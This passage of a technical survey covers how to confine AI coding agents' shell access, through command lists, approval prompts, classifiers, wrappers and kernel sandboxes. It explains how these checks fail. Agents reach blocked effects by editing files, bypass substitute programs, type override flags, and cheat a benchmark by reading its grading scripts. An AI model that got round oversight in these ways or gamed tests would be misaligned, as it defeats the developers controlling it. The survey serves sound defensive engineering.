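The study probably understates the number of gaps, because the model can't think of every command and ShellSieve confirmed each gap it reported by running the command. However, the standard for completeness is strict, because the researchers infer the list author's intent from the commands the list blocks. Someone who blocks the usual deletion command may only want to prevent accidental deletions. In a standard setup, a command missing from the list also goes to the evaluator instead of running automatically. The gaps matter most when an attacker is looking for them. Projects often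 publish their denylists with their code, and ShellSieve's entire run took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, so an attacker could search a particular list very cheaply.

Few others have checked whether such policies hold in practice. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and classified only two as doing so. None of the 39 dealt with errors people make when writing a policy.

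### Allowlist entries that can start other programs

An allowlist doesn't have to cover every dangerous command, because any unlisted command needs approval. However, one entry may allow far more than its author intended. An interpreter runs whatever code it is given, a build tool runs whatever the project's build file contains, and a package manager can run scripts supplied with a project. Some development tools only prepare an environment and start another program in it, so a rule that allows the tool also allows any command written after its name. For these tools, Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command.

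Broad allowlist entries are common. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created their own allow rule for the shell. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file let Codex start another copy of itself with its safeguards switched off. Users tend to write such rules because the prompts interrupt them, so a very strict approval policy can end up protecting less than a moderate one.

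Auto mode in Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, so commands that match them still go to the classifier. It recognizes these rules with a built-in list of interpreters, shells and package managers. Chen and Lin found at least one standard utility missing from the list and reported the omission to Anthropic, which had already acknowledged that any such list would have gaps.

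OpenAI advises users to allow precise commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, rather than a whole interpreter. This limits which program starts, but not what it does if the agent can edit the test files or the source code of an allowed program such as report-orders. An allowlist is therefore reliable only for programs whose behavior the agent can't alter, and preventing such changes requires file permissions or a sandbox.

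OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows entries that nearly meet this condition. The company lets its own agents view proposed code changes and run three kubectl subcommands that display the state of a cluster. The subcommand's name largely determines what kubectl does, and the project's files don't affect it. The shop could allow the same three subcommands and leave every other use of kubectl to an evaluator.

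The harness must also apply the list to everything the shell can do. In versions of the code editor Cursor before 2.3, the agent could run certain built-in shell commands without the user's approval even if they weren't on the allowlist, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026).

### How well people review prompts

An ask-list works only if someone considers each request. In its account of building auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It said the likely cause was approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them. By August 2026, the acceptance rate was 97%.

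A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they don't simply accept whatever appears on the screen. But plans leave more room for differences of taste than single commands do.

Anthropic tested how closely people attend to permission prompts in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experiment changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of those who saw the command early in their session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six of the commands that the classifier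 allowed, so adding their review would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

The testers worked in an artificial project where nothing of their own was at risk, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. A developer looking at a command for the shop's live database would probably be more careful. Still, the gap is very large, and low stakes alone can't easily explain the drop after 50 prompts. Anthropic also analyzed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

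### Classifiers in place of people

Interactive sessions of Claude Code now start in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). This mode uses a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes tool output, where injected instructions usually arrive. As a result, the classifier can't distinguish a server name the agent looked up from one it made up.

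The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word answer and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model examines the same material again, reasoning step by step. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real out-of-scope ones. Adding the second stage cut unnecessary blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. In the orders example, a classifier could wrongly read the developer's message "fix the wrong totals" as consent to correct the production database.

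Codex uses a separate agent, Auto-review, to judge only the actions that would leave the Codex sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode on 128 requests that left the target, extent or risk of the work unclear. They got far worse results than Anthropic did.

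| Approver | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode (Anthropic) | 52 real out-of-scope actions; 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode (Anthropic) | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | not measured |
| Claude Code auto mode (Anthropic) | attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | not reported |
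| Claude Code auto mode (Ji and colleagues) | 160 actions the classifier reviewed, on ambiguous requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Codex Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | synthetic out-of-scope actions; real actions that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Codex Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | synthetic prompt injection | 0.7% | not reported |

The rates differ mainly because the tests were different. Ji and colleagues chose requests on which even a careful person might hesitate, and they ran their test in April 2026, before Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects. The miss rate across all 253 state-changing actions in their study was 81.0%. This is higher than the rate for reviewed actions alone, mainly because 36.8% of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode permits without review. When the expected command was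 unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. A gate on shell commands can't block these edits because they don't go through the shell.

These figures suggest that a classifier does well when the danger is visible in the command, but badly when the danger depends on what the user meant. Neither vendor presents its classifier as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which attackers could mislead Auto-review, and they don't expect systems like this ever to give deterministic guarantees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

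### Approval after a trial run

A classifier that receives only text, like a rule, has difficulty detecting harm in the code that a command starts. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a project's own tool and the tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a second version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Of the dangerous tasks, 71.6% ended in harm with no approval step and 62.7% with auto mode. The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on a small OpenAI model, so Anthropic's deployment may do better.

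Judging the text more strictly didn't solve this. When the researchers gave their own approver the full conversation without any information about effects, harm fell to 17.6%, but the approver also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because it had no way to tell them from the harmful cases.

Caper first runs the command in a container without network access, records what it does, and gives the approver a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any passwords read. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. Harm fell to 7.8%, and only 1.0% of the safe twins were blocked. When a model instead predicted the effects from the code, harm was even lower, at 3.9%, but false blocks stayed at 61.8%. Observing the effects mainly helps the approver permit harmless commands with confidence.

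The method suits changes to local files much better than changes to remote services. Caper can undo a deletion inside its container but not an update to the shop's production database, so it cuts off the network during the trial. The approver would learn that the agent's script had tried to connect to the database server, and could refuse on that ground, but wouldn't learn which rows the script would have changed. A malicious tool could also detect the trial and avoid doing harm until it ended. Wu and colleagues didn't test against such an attacker.

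### What lists do well

Lists are fast and predictable, and a developer can see exactly why a rule blocked a command. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with a checker that simplifies a command and scores it by its structure, the program it starts, the files it names and its resemblance to known dangerous patterns. The checker allows commands with low scores, refuses those with high scores and can send the rest to a model. On a balanced test set, it wrongly blocked 0.91% of harmless commands, and its reported accuracy implies that it caught about three quarters of the dangerous ones. Without the model, it was nearly as accurate and took 0.34 milliseconds per command, compared with 17 to 460 milliseconds for model-based checkers.

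With CARE, 69.6% of the dangerous tasks in Wu and colleagues' hidden-tool tests still ended in harm, barely fewer than with no approval. Liu and colleagues describe CARE as an addition to a sandbox, not a replacement for one. The two results together show that a sandbox is still needed, because checking a command's text works only when the command looks dangerous.

Simple rules often catch honest mistakes because the agent has no reason to disguise its command. An agent that confuses production with staging, for example, will probably use psql in the ordinary form. The refusal can also help the agent recover. Codex rules can include a reason and an alternative, so the shop's refusal message could suggest report-orders.

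Lists can also limit approval prompts to the few commands a person should review. In Claude Code, an explicit ask rule still triggers a prompt in auto mode. The shop could therefore let the tests and report-orders run freely and move deploy-staging from the allowlist to an ask rule. The developer would then see only a few prompts per task, each before a deployment, and would be more likely to read them. But a prompt shows only the command's text, so unless deploy-staging takes its target as an argument, the developer can't tell whether the new code is going to staging or to production.

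## Wrappers that replace a general program with a few operations

A wrapper is a program that offers a few checked operations instead of letting the agent use a more powerful program directly. For example, deploy-staging would be a wrapper if it could install code only in staging, and the developer would then not have to check its target before each deployment. Developers build wrappers as substitute programs that the shell finds before the original, as hooks that the harness runs before each tool call, or as separate processes that hold the credential. All three can refuse the same request, but they differ in what the agent can still do afterward.

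### A substitute in the search path

When a command starts with a bare name such as psql, the shell looks through a list of directories, called the search path, and starts the first program with that name. A developer can put a small program named psql in a directory near the front of the list. The substitute checks the arguments, then either rejects the command or starts the real psql by its full path.

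Apache Magpie's *agent-guard*, part of a framework for maintaining open-source projects with agents, supports this method for git and GitHub's command-line client. It works with any harness. Programs pass the search path to the programs they start, so the substitute also runs when a script calls git by name.

However, the agent's shell can change the search path, and a command that gives a program's full path doesn't use it. Taking away the agent's permission to start the real psql would not help, because the substitute runs as the same user and would lose that permission too. A Python script can also use a database library to reach the database without starting psql.

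### A hook before each tool call

Claude Code sends the proposed command to a hook as structured text and waits. If the hook blocks the command, the model receives the reason. If the hook exits without a decision, the normal permission rules apply.

An agent can't avoid a hook by changing the search path, but a hook, like a command list, checks only the command's text. Agent-guard looks inside nested shells and refuses a line that mentions git if it can't determine what the line runs, but Apache Magpie acknowledges that agent-guard can't check a script that the agent writes in one step and runs in another. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a related gap in tests of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. These agents apply access checks to individual tools, not to the whole process, so the shell can make a file change that the file-editing tool has refused.

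If a Claude Code hook crashes, times out or has a mistyped path, the tool call normally continues to the usual permission check. Anthropic has added a setting that blocks the call instead, but users have to switch it on. Agent-guard also lets commands through when it breaks, so that a fault doesn't stop a maintainer's work. That is reasonable for a rule about commit messages but not for one about access to a production database. Each of its rules also accepts an override typed into the command itself, which is meant for the maintainer but can be typed by the agent too.

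Hooks are still useful for rules that the operating system can't express. For example, agent-guard blocks a comment on a proposed code change if it would notify anyone other than the change's author, and gives the model instructions for rewriting it. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) presents a similar command filter as a demonstration of flexibility, not as a structurally enforced boundary.

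A substitute or a hook can refuse a command, but the original program still works. Either one confines the agent only if the agent cannot reach the original program, its equivalents or the credential. But approved commands also run as the agent's user, so they would lose access to the credential too. Running the approved operation as a different user avoids this.

### A separate process under another identity

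The shop could create an account named deployer and store the cloud token in a file that only this account can read. A small service would run as deployer and accept requests from other programs on the machine. The deploy-staging command that the agent starts would only send a request to this service and print the reply. The service would check the request and use the token itself, so the token would never enter a process that the agent controls.

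The agent can still start curl, kubectl and Python, but these programs have no token to use, so the shop no longer has to find every program that could do the same job.

This works only if the two accounts are really separate. The agent normally runs as the developer, so it could bypass the wrapper if the developer's configuration files held another copy of the token, or if the developer could run any command as the machine's administrator without a password.

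Li and colleagues judge defenses by security researcher James Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor, the component that checks every access in a system. Nothing should be able to bypass the monitor or tamper with it, and people should be able to verify it. The table applies the first two criteria to the wrappers.

| Design | Can the agent bypass the check? | Can the agent alter the check? | Who can read the credential? |
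|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute program | yes, through the original or an equivalent | yes, by changing the search path | the agent |
| Hook | yes, from inside a script | yes, if it can edit the hook's files or settings | the agent |
| Separate process | only with another credential | no, if the accounts are separate | the service |

Anderson's third criterion favors a service with very little code.

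### deploy-staging in pseudocode

```
# Runs as "deployer". The agent's account cannot edit this file
# or the log, and cannot read the token.

TARGET = "staging"
TOKEN  = read_file(TOKEN_FILE)

handle(request, caller):
    log(now, caller, request)

    if fields(request) != {"version"}:
        return refuse("send a version and nothing else")
    if request.version is not exactly 40 characters from 0-9 and a-f:
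        return refuse("version must be a full commit ID")

    package = find_finished_build(request.version)
    if there is no package:
        return refuse("no finished build of this version")

    result = start(program     = INSTALLER,
                   arguments   = ["--target", TARGET, "--package", package],
                   environment = {"TOKEN": TOKEN})

    log(now, caller, request.version, result.status)
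    return result.status
```

The destination is a constant. The service ignores the agent's settings and gives the installer a new environment containing only the token.

A commit ID identifies one saved version of the code. Requiring exactly 40 characters from a fixed set keeps out spaces, slashes and hyphens, so nobody can pass a file path or an extra option in place of the ID.

The service passes the installer a list of arguments instead of composing a line of text for a shell. Anthropic lets users start hooks either way. With a list, each argument reaches the program exactly as written, whereas a shell first interprets characters such as quotation marks and dollar signs.

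The service also installs only finished builds from a separate build server. If it compiled the project itself, it would run build scripts that the agent may have edited, in a process that holds the token. For the same reason, the installer must not run scripts from the package. The reply contains only a status, because the installer's full output might include the token. The log records both refused and successful requests, and the agent can't edit it.

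The agent still decides what code runs in staging. If staging servers can connect to the production database, the agent could reach production through a valid deployment. The wrapper can't prevent that, so the shop would have to separate the two environments. It should also replace the token with one valid only in staging, which would limit the damage from a bug in the installer.

The shop could rebuild report-orders the same way, keeping the database password under a second account and running a fixed query that takes an order number. The new version could leave out the delivery note, which the agent doesn't need for checking totals, so customers could no longer use that field to send the agent instructions.

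### How one free-form argument creates a confused deputy

Suppose the agent sometimes needs more detail about a failed deployment, so a developer adds an "options" field whose text the service passes to the installer. One of the installer's options selects the target. A request can now specify production as the target, and if the installer uses the last target it receives, the service installs the code there. The service has become a confused deputy, because it uses its own token, which is valid in production, for a request that may have come from a customer's delivery note.

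Hardy explains why repairs like rejecting any option that specifies a target failed for the compiler that overwrote its company's billing file. Checking for that file's name would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and blocking the whole directory would have prevented legitimate uses. The operating system's conditions for opening a file grew to include fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy also points out that the compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler extra authority. Likewise, a deployment script that is harmless with the user's own permissions can become dangerous when a service runs it with a stronger token.

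It is safer to add a yes-or-no field named "detailed" and have the service choose the corresponding installer option. If there are *v* finished builds, the service can start at most 2*v* different commands, all targeting staging. With free text, listing the possible commands requires knowing every option the installer accepts, including any that its next version adds.

### Restricted shells, sudo rules and forced commands

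Administrators have long had to give people limited access to powerful programs, and the manuals for their tools describe similar weaknesses.

A restricted shell is a version of Bash that refuses certain operations. According to Debian's *The Restricted Shell*, the user can't change the search path, start a program by its full path, move to another directory or redirect output to a file. These restrictions close some of the gaps in a substitute program, but Bash lifts them for any shell script the user runs. The manual therefore tells administrators to permit only a few verified commands and no shell scripts, and it recommends containers and similar systems as more secure. A coding agent could hardly work under those conditions, since much of its job is running a project's own scripts.

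Sudo starts a program as another user, often the administrator, if a rule permits it. The shop could use it instead of a permanent service, with a rule that lets the agent's account run only deploy-staging as deployer. The sudo manual, as Arch Linux publishes it, warns of several mistakes in such rules:

- An asterisk matches spaces, as in Claude Code's rules, so a rule intended to let someone read one log file may also let them name a second, confidential file.
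- A rule that permits everything except certain programs is "advisory at best", because a user can run a copy of an excluded program under another name.
- Many editors, mail programs and text viewers can start a shell, which then has the other user's permissions.
- If the user can edit the permitted program, they can replace it with something else.

Sudo can check arguments against a more exact pattern and can stop many programs from starting others, but the manual recommends a separate script for complicated argument checks. A sudo rule suits a program that already allows only a few operations, like the new deploy-staging. A rule for all of psql would let the agent do anything psql can do with the other account's permissions.

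SSH, the usual program for logging in to remote machines, can tie a key to one command. According to OpenBSD's *sshd*, the server runs this fixed command whenever someone connects with that key and ignores the command the user requested. It saves the requested text in an environment variable, where the fixed command can read and check it. For example, authprogs, which Debian distributes, compares the request with a list that the administrator has written. The restriction would be worthless if the fixed command passed the text to a shell without checking it. The administrator must also add the "restrict" option, because otherwise the key may still let the user relay network connections through the server.

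For the shop, a forced command has an advantage over a local account because the cloud token can stay on a separate server. The developer's machine needs only a key that can request staging deployments. If the agent copies the key, it can do no more than it could with deploy-staging.

### Removing the shell

Some developers go further and remove the shell. *Why giving your coding agent shell access is a bad idea* (Gasperowicz, 2026) proposes giving the agent typed functions, which accept only specified fields. Each function holds one credential for one service and offers a few operations, such as create, update, delete and status. The model never receives the credential. Monk, which published the article, sells such a system.

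Gasperowicz argues that a sandbox for files leaves the main danger in place, because an agent can still use a cloud key inside it for anything the key permits. This is a good reason to keep the key out of the sandbox but a weaker reason to remove the shell, since a separate process can hold the key while the agent keeps its shell for other work. Narrow functions can also be unsafe. A "delete" operation on the production database can do serious damage however carefully the function checks its fields. Gasperowicz accepts shell access for disposable systems, short-lived credentials, supervised work and exploratory research.

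An agent loses little without a shell when its job is small and predictable. *From Skill to Agent* (Lewis, 2026) describes a skill for recording working hours in a service called Harvest. The access token was in an environment variable, and the only safeguard was an instruction in the skill's text not to read it. Lewis replaced the skill with an agent that could perform certain Harvest operations, which are nearly all that recording hours requires, but couldn't run shell commands or read files.

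Wrappers reduce performance much more on broader work. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same office tasks with different tools. The tasks came from TheAgentCompany, which has 174 tasks in a simulated software company, and APEX-Agents, which has 480 in banking, consulting and law. In a middle option, the model wrote small programs that could combine the typed tools but do nothing else. The table gives average scores, with partial credit.

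| Tools | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programs limited to typed tools | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Shell | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |

The shell also cost less, averaging $0.37 per task with Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, compared with $1.20 for typed tools. The gap in scores was widest in software engineering, the work closest to that of a coding agent, and narrowest in corporate law.

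More than nine in ten shell calls combined steps through features such as pipes, loops or multi-line scripts. But this explains only part of the shell's advantage, because the programs limited to typed tools could also combine steps and scored far lower. The shell also gave the models operations that were not in the tool catalogue. The researchers wrote TheAgentCompany's 60 typed tools themselves, and a better set might have narrowed the gap. Training may also explain part of the gap, since developers train current models heavily on shell commands, and about a third of the calls that ran restricted programs on TheAgentCompany failed.

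During development, the same freedom let agents with a shell cheat by taking answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts or reading the simulated coworkers' files instead of asking the coworkers. Mak and colleagues kept the shell but blocked access to the repository and encrypted the files. They recommend a shell where the organization can isolate it, and restricted programs where rules require a fixed list of actions.

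The agent could keep the shell for editing code and running tests, and use production data and the staging cluster only through the two wrappers. Mak and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, since their shell could reach the office services directly, so how much it would reduce completed work is unknown. Some delays are foreseeable, such as when the agent needs the tax on each item and report-orders doesn't print it. The agent then has to stop until a developer adds the field, whereas with psql and the production password it could get the figures in seconds.

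## How an operating-system sandbox confines commands and files

A wrapper limits only the operations it offers. The agent still edits code and runs tests through the shell, and those commands can open any file the developer can open. One of them could rewrite the original report-orders command, which the shop's allowlist lets the agent run without approval. An operating-system sandbox limits what the running process can do, whatever command text started it.

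### One command from launch to refusal

Suppose the agent still lacks the tax on each item, so it writes a Python script that edits report-orders to print the tax. The script is in the project folder, but report-orders is elsewhere in the developer's home directory. On Linux, Python can change a file only by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The harness therefore has the kernel restrict the process before Python starts.

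The harness first launches bubblewrap, an open-source program that places the command in new namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a resource, such as the list of running processes, the network connections or the folder tree. According to Anthropic, the new network namespace in Claude Code's sandbox has no connection to the machine's network, so traffic can leave only through a relay that the harness runs outside the sandbox.

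Creating namespaces normally requires administrator rights. Linux avoids this requirement with user namespaces, which give a process administrator rights that apply only inside the namespace. Cursor's *Run Modes* warns script authors that, as a result, a sandboxed command on Linux runs with user ID 0, the administrator's, though it has no extra rights on the real machine. Ubuntu has restricted user namespaces since version 24.04, which stops bubblewrap from working. OpenAI's *Sandbox* suggests lifting the restriction for the whole machine, while Anthropic exempts only bubblewrap, which is safer.

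Next, bubblewrap builds the folder tree available to the command. It can mount the whole disk as read-only, then the project folder and a temporary folder on top as writable. It can also leave a folder out, so the command can't open anything in it by any name.

Landlock, a kernel feature available since Linux 5.13, does a similar job without changing the folder tree. A process gives the kernel a list of folders and the rights to keep in each, such as reading, writing or deleting, and gives up those rights everywhere else. It can add restrictions later but can't remove any. Because Landlock and bubblewrap overlap, products usually rely on one for files and use the other as a fallback. Cursor uses Landlock first and falls back on bubblewrap. Codex uses bubblewrap first and falls back on Landlock, according to OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, a third-party reading of its source code.

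Some programs, such as sudo, run with their owner's rights no matter who starts them, so a confined process could try to gain privileges by launching one. The no_new_privs flag makes the kernel ignore those extra rights. Once a process has set the flag, it can't clear it.

The last restriction is a seccomp filter, a short program that the kernel runs at every system call to decide whether to allow it. A filter can block kinds of system call that a build or test never needs, such as those that load new code into the kernel. It can't easily determine which file a call concerns, because it receives only the memory address where the file's name is stored. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, gives this as a reason that Cursor also needs Landlock. In Claude Code the filter is optional and blocks Unix sockets, which are channels to other programs on the same machine.

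Python now starts, loads its libraries and reads the script, all of which the sandbox permits. It then tries to open report-orders for writing. That file is in a read-only part of the tree, so the kernel returns an error and the file stays unchanged. If the script started a second program to make the change, that would fail too, because a new process inherits its parent's namespaces, Landlock rules, filter and flag. OpenAI likewise says that Codex's restrictions apply to every descendant of the first command.

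When the sandbox blocks a command, the harness passes the error text to the model, which may not interpret it correctly. Haugland reports that Cursor's agent often retried the same command unchanged. Cursor then changed the output to name the restriction responsible and, in some cases, to recommend requesting more access. Agents recovered much better after this change, although requesting more access can also result in a command running outside the sandbox.

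### Why rewording a command doesn't help

A command list has to anticipate every command that could cause a given change. In the sandbox, the rule for writing is much simpler. Let *W* be the set of writable paths. For every command *c*, and for every path *p* that *c* or any of its child processes tries to change,

the kernel permits the change if and only if *p* ∈ *W*.

(Ordinary file permissions still apply.) The condition doesn't depend on the text of *c*. The dozens of file-deleting programs that Chen and Lin found missing from denylists all use the same few system calls, so one sandbox rule covers them all, along with any that the agent writes itself. Anthropic writes in its documentation that the boundary ["holds regardless of what the model chose to run"].

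The rule also does not depend on a command's purpose. The sandbox would allow the cleanup command described earlier, which also deletes the source code, because that code is in *W*, where the agent needs write access to do its job.

Some files inside the project still need protection because other programs will act on them later. Git runs small scripts called hooks at certain moments, and editors and harnesses load settings from the project folder. A confined command that could edit these files could plant instructions for a program that later runs outside the sandbox. All three vendors make such files read-only, even inside writable folders. Codex protects the whole .git folder, where git keeps a project's history, so a command has to run outside the sandbox to save a commit. Claude Code and Cursor protect only git's hooks and configuration, so commits work inside the sandbox. Claude Code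 also protects the folder that holds a project's skills, so a sandboxed command can't rewrite the shop's two rules if the skill is stored there.

### Seatbelt on macOS

macOS has no namespaces or Landlock. Agents there use Seatbelt, a sandbox that Apple introduced in 2007 and deprecated in 2016, though Chrome and other major programs still depend on it. The harness writes a profile, which is a list of rules about files, network connections and other requests, and starts the command under it with a tool named sandbox-exec. As on Linux, the profile also binds every process that the command starts.

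According to Haugland, Cursor considered three alternatives. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program the agent might run, so programs the agent had written or altered would have carried Cursor's signature. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs. Virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory.

Seatbelt rules can contain patterns, and macOS checks them when a program tries to access a file, so one rule can protect the git hooks in every folder, including folders that don't exist yet. A sandbox built from mounted folders has to find the files first. Haugland calls this search the slowest part of Cursor's Linux sandbox. Anthropic also offers its sandbox as a separate program, the sandbox runtime, which can confine a whole Claude Code session. Anthropic warns that on Linux the runtime lists the files to protect only once, at launch.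 If the agent downloads a second repository during the session, its hooks are unprotected.

### Current defaults

The default sandbox depends on the product. The table is based on the vendors' documentation, which for Codex is OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and the sandbox overview.

| | Claude Code (October 2026) | Codex (May and June 2026) | Cursor (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | no | yes | yes, for shell commands not on the allowlist |
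| Writable | working folder, a temporary folder | workspace, temporary folders | workspace, temporary folders |
| Readable | nearly the whole computer, including credential files | not limited unless the user blocks paths | whole computer, unless the user selects Workspace mode |
| Network | no site until someone approves it | off | built-in list of sites for packages and tools |
| Linux mechanism | bubblewrap, optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap and seccomp | Landlock and seccomp, or bubblewrap |
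| Native Windows | no sandbox | own sandbox | Linux sandbox inside Windows (as of February 2026) |

Cursor's entry describes Auto-review, its recommended mode since May 29, 2026. The largest difference, in the first row, is that Codex confines every routine command by default, while a command that passes Claude Code's auto-mode classifier runs with the developer's full access unless someone has turned on the sandbox.

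Anthropic argued for sandboxes when it introduced its own. Its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because a confined command doesn't need individual approval. The sandbox still has to be optional on some machines, because it doesn't run on native Windows and a few common tools, including Docker, don't work inside it.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

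Everything described so far is a process sandbox, which runs the confined command on the developer's own system under extra restrictions. The alternatives separate the command further from that system.

A container uses the same kernel features, including namespaces, but gives the command its own folder tree, built from a prepared image, so the developer's files are absent unless someone adds them. Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the command and the real one. The second kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles the command's system calls itself, making only limited requests to the host. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. Small virtual machines, or microVMs, such as Amazon's Firecracker, leave out most of that hardware to start faster.

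The start times below come from Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, who built a process sandbox of that name for agents.

| Design | What it shares with the host | Approximate start time | What a kernel flaw could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Sandlock) | kernel, installed programs, any files not blocked | 6 ms | the whole host |
| Process sandbox (bubblewrap) | the same | 30 ms | the whole host |
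| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | kernel, any folders added to it | 300 ms | the whole host |
| gVisor | host kernel, but behind gVisor's own | 200 ms | the host only if the command can reach the flaw through gVisor |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | hardware and the software that runs the virtual machine | 100 ms | the virtual machine; reaching the host takes a second flaw |

Wang and Zheng's benchmarks cover only Sandlock and Docker, so the other start-up times are rough guides. Those times do show that stronger separation doesn't have to mean a slower start, since the microVM starts faster than the container. How often the sandbox has to start matters more. Starting a new container for each of 200 commands takes a minute in total, compared with 1.2 seconds for Sandlock. If the agent keeps one container or virtual machine for the whole session, it has to start it only once, and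 the difference almost disappears.

The last column is based on how the designs work, not on measured rates of escape. Rashidi found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark. Container escape is still a real risk. In 2024, developers patched a flaw that had let a specially made container reach the host's files. The flaw was in runc, the program that starts containers for Docker and many other systems. Rashidi also describes SandboxEscapeBench, a test in which capable models found and exploited known weaknesses that researchers had put into containers.

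A process sandbox is a reasonable choice against mistakes such as confusing staging with production or being too eager to finish, because an agent making them is unlikely to attack the kernel. It also lets the agent use the tools already on the machine. The case for a virtual machine is stronger when the agent runs code from strangers, which may have been written to escape the sandbox. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the attacks that Sandlock should withstand, and they write that for hostile programs from many customers on shared machines, "a microVM remains the right answer". Anthropic runs cloud sessions of Claude Code in virtual machines.

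Stronger separation, such as a virtual machine, doesn't protect what the developer puts inside. The agent can still ruin the project if the virtual machine has write access to the project folder, and it can send out any data it can read if the machine has internet access.

### Sandlock's split between fixed rules and a supervisor

Sandlock combines Landlock and seccomp without bubblewrap, containers or administrator rights. It addresses a weakness of the sandboxes above, whose rules must be set before the command starts. In Wang and Zheng's example, one step installs packages and then runs tests. The installation needs the network, but the tests shouldn't have it, so no single fixed rule covers both.

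Sandlock uses Landlock and an ordinary seccomp filter for rules that don't depend on what happens during the run, such as which folders the command may change and which kinds of system call it may never make. The kernel enforces these rules by itself. For the remaining decisions, such as whether a connection goes to a permitted server, the filter pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. The supervisor can allow the call, refuse it or carry it out on the command's behalf. If Sandlock can't enforce a rule reliably, it refuses the operation, and it won't start on a kernel older than Linux 6.12.

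When the supervisor pauses a call to inspect it, another part of the same program could replace the server's address after the supervisor approves it and before the kernel uses it, because the address is in the command's own memory. Sandlock avoids this by copying the address once, checking the copy and making the connection itself with that copy, so the kernel never reads the original again.

The supervisor can also report which program is about to start, and the harness can then tighten the rules. For example, the harness could withdraw network access for the rest of the run when the test program starts. The network rule provides the confinement, and Wang and Zheng treat the program's name only as a signal, since hostile code can rename a program or imitate it.

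On a laptop processor, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, while Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same trivial command. Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, handled 75,200 write requests per second inside Sandlock and 75,500 without it, which is within the normal variation between runs. Inside Docker, it reached about 76% of the unconfined rate. Sandlock's overhead is higher when its supervisor has to act. A short exchange of messages took 55 microseconds instead of 20, but this is negligible next to a model call that takes seconds.

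These measurements favor Sandlock somewhat. The Redis test used mostly fixed rules, so the supervisor did little work. Sandlock can capture file changes for later approval, and its standard method for this sends file operations through the supervisor. Wang and Zheng didn't time a large build, which opens thousands of files, using this method. Their security test was ten yes-or-no checks, such as whether a forbidden folder stayed unreadable. Sandlock passed all ten, which shows that the rules work as intended but not how well they would withstand a determined attacker.

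### What went wrong in 290 reports

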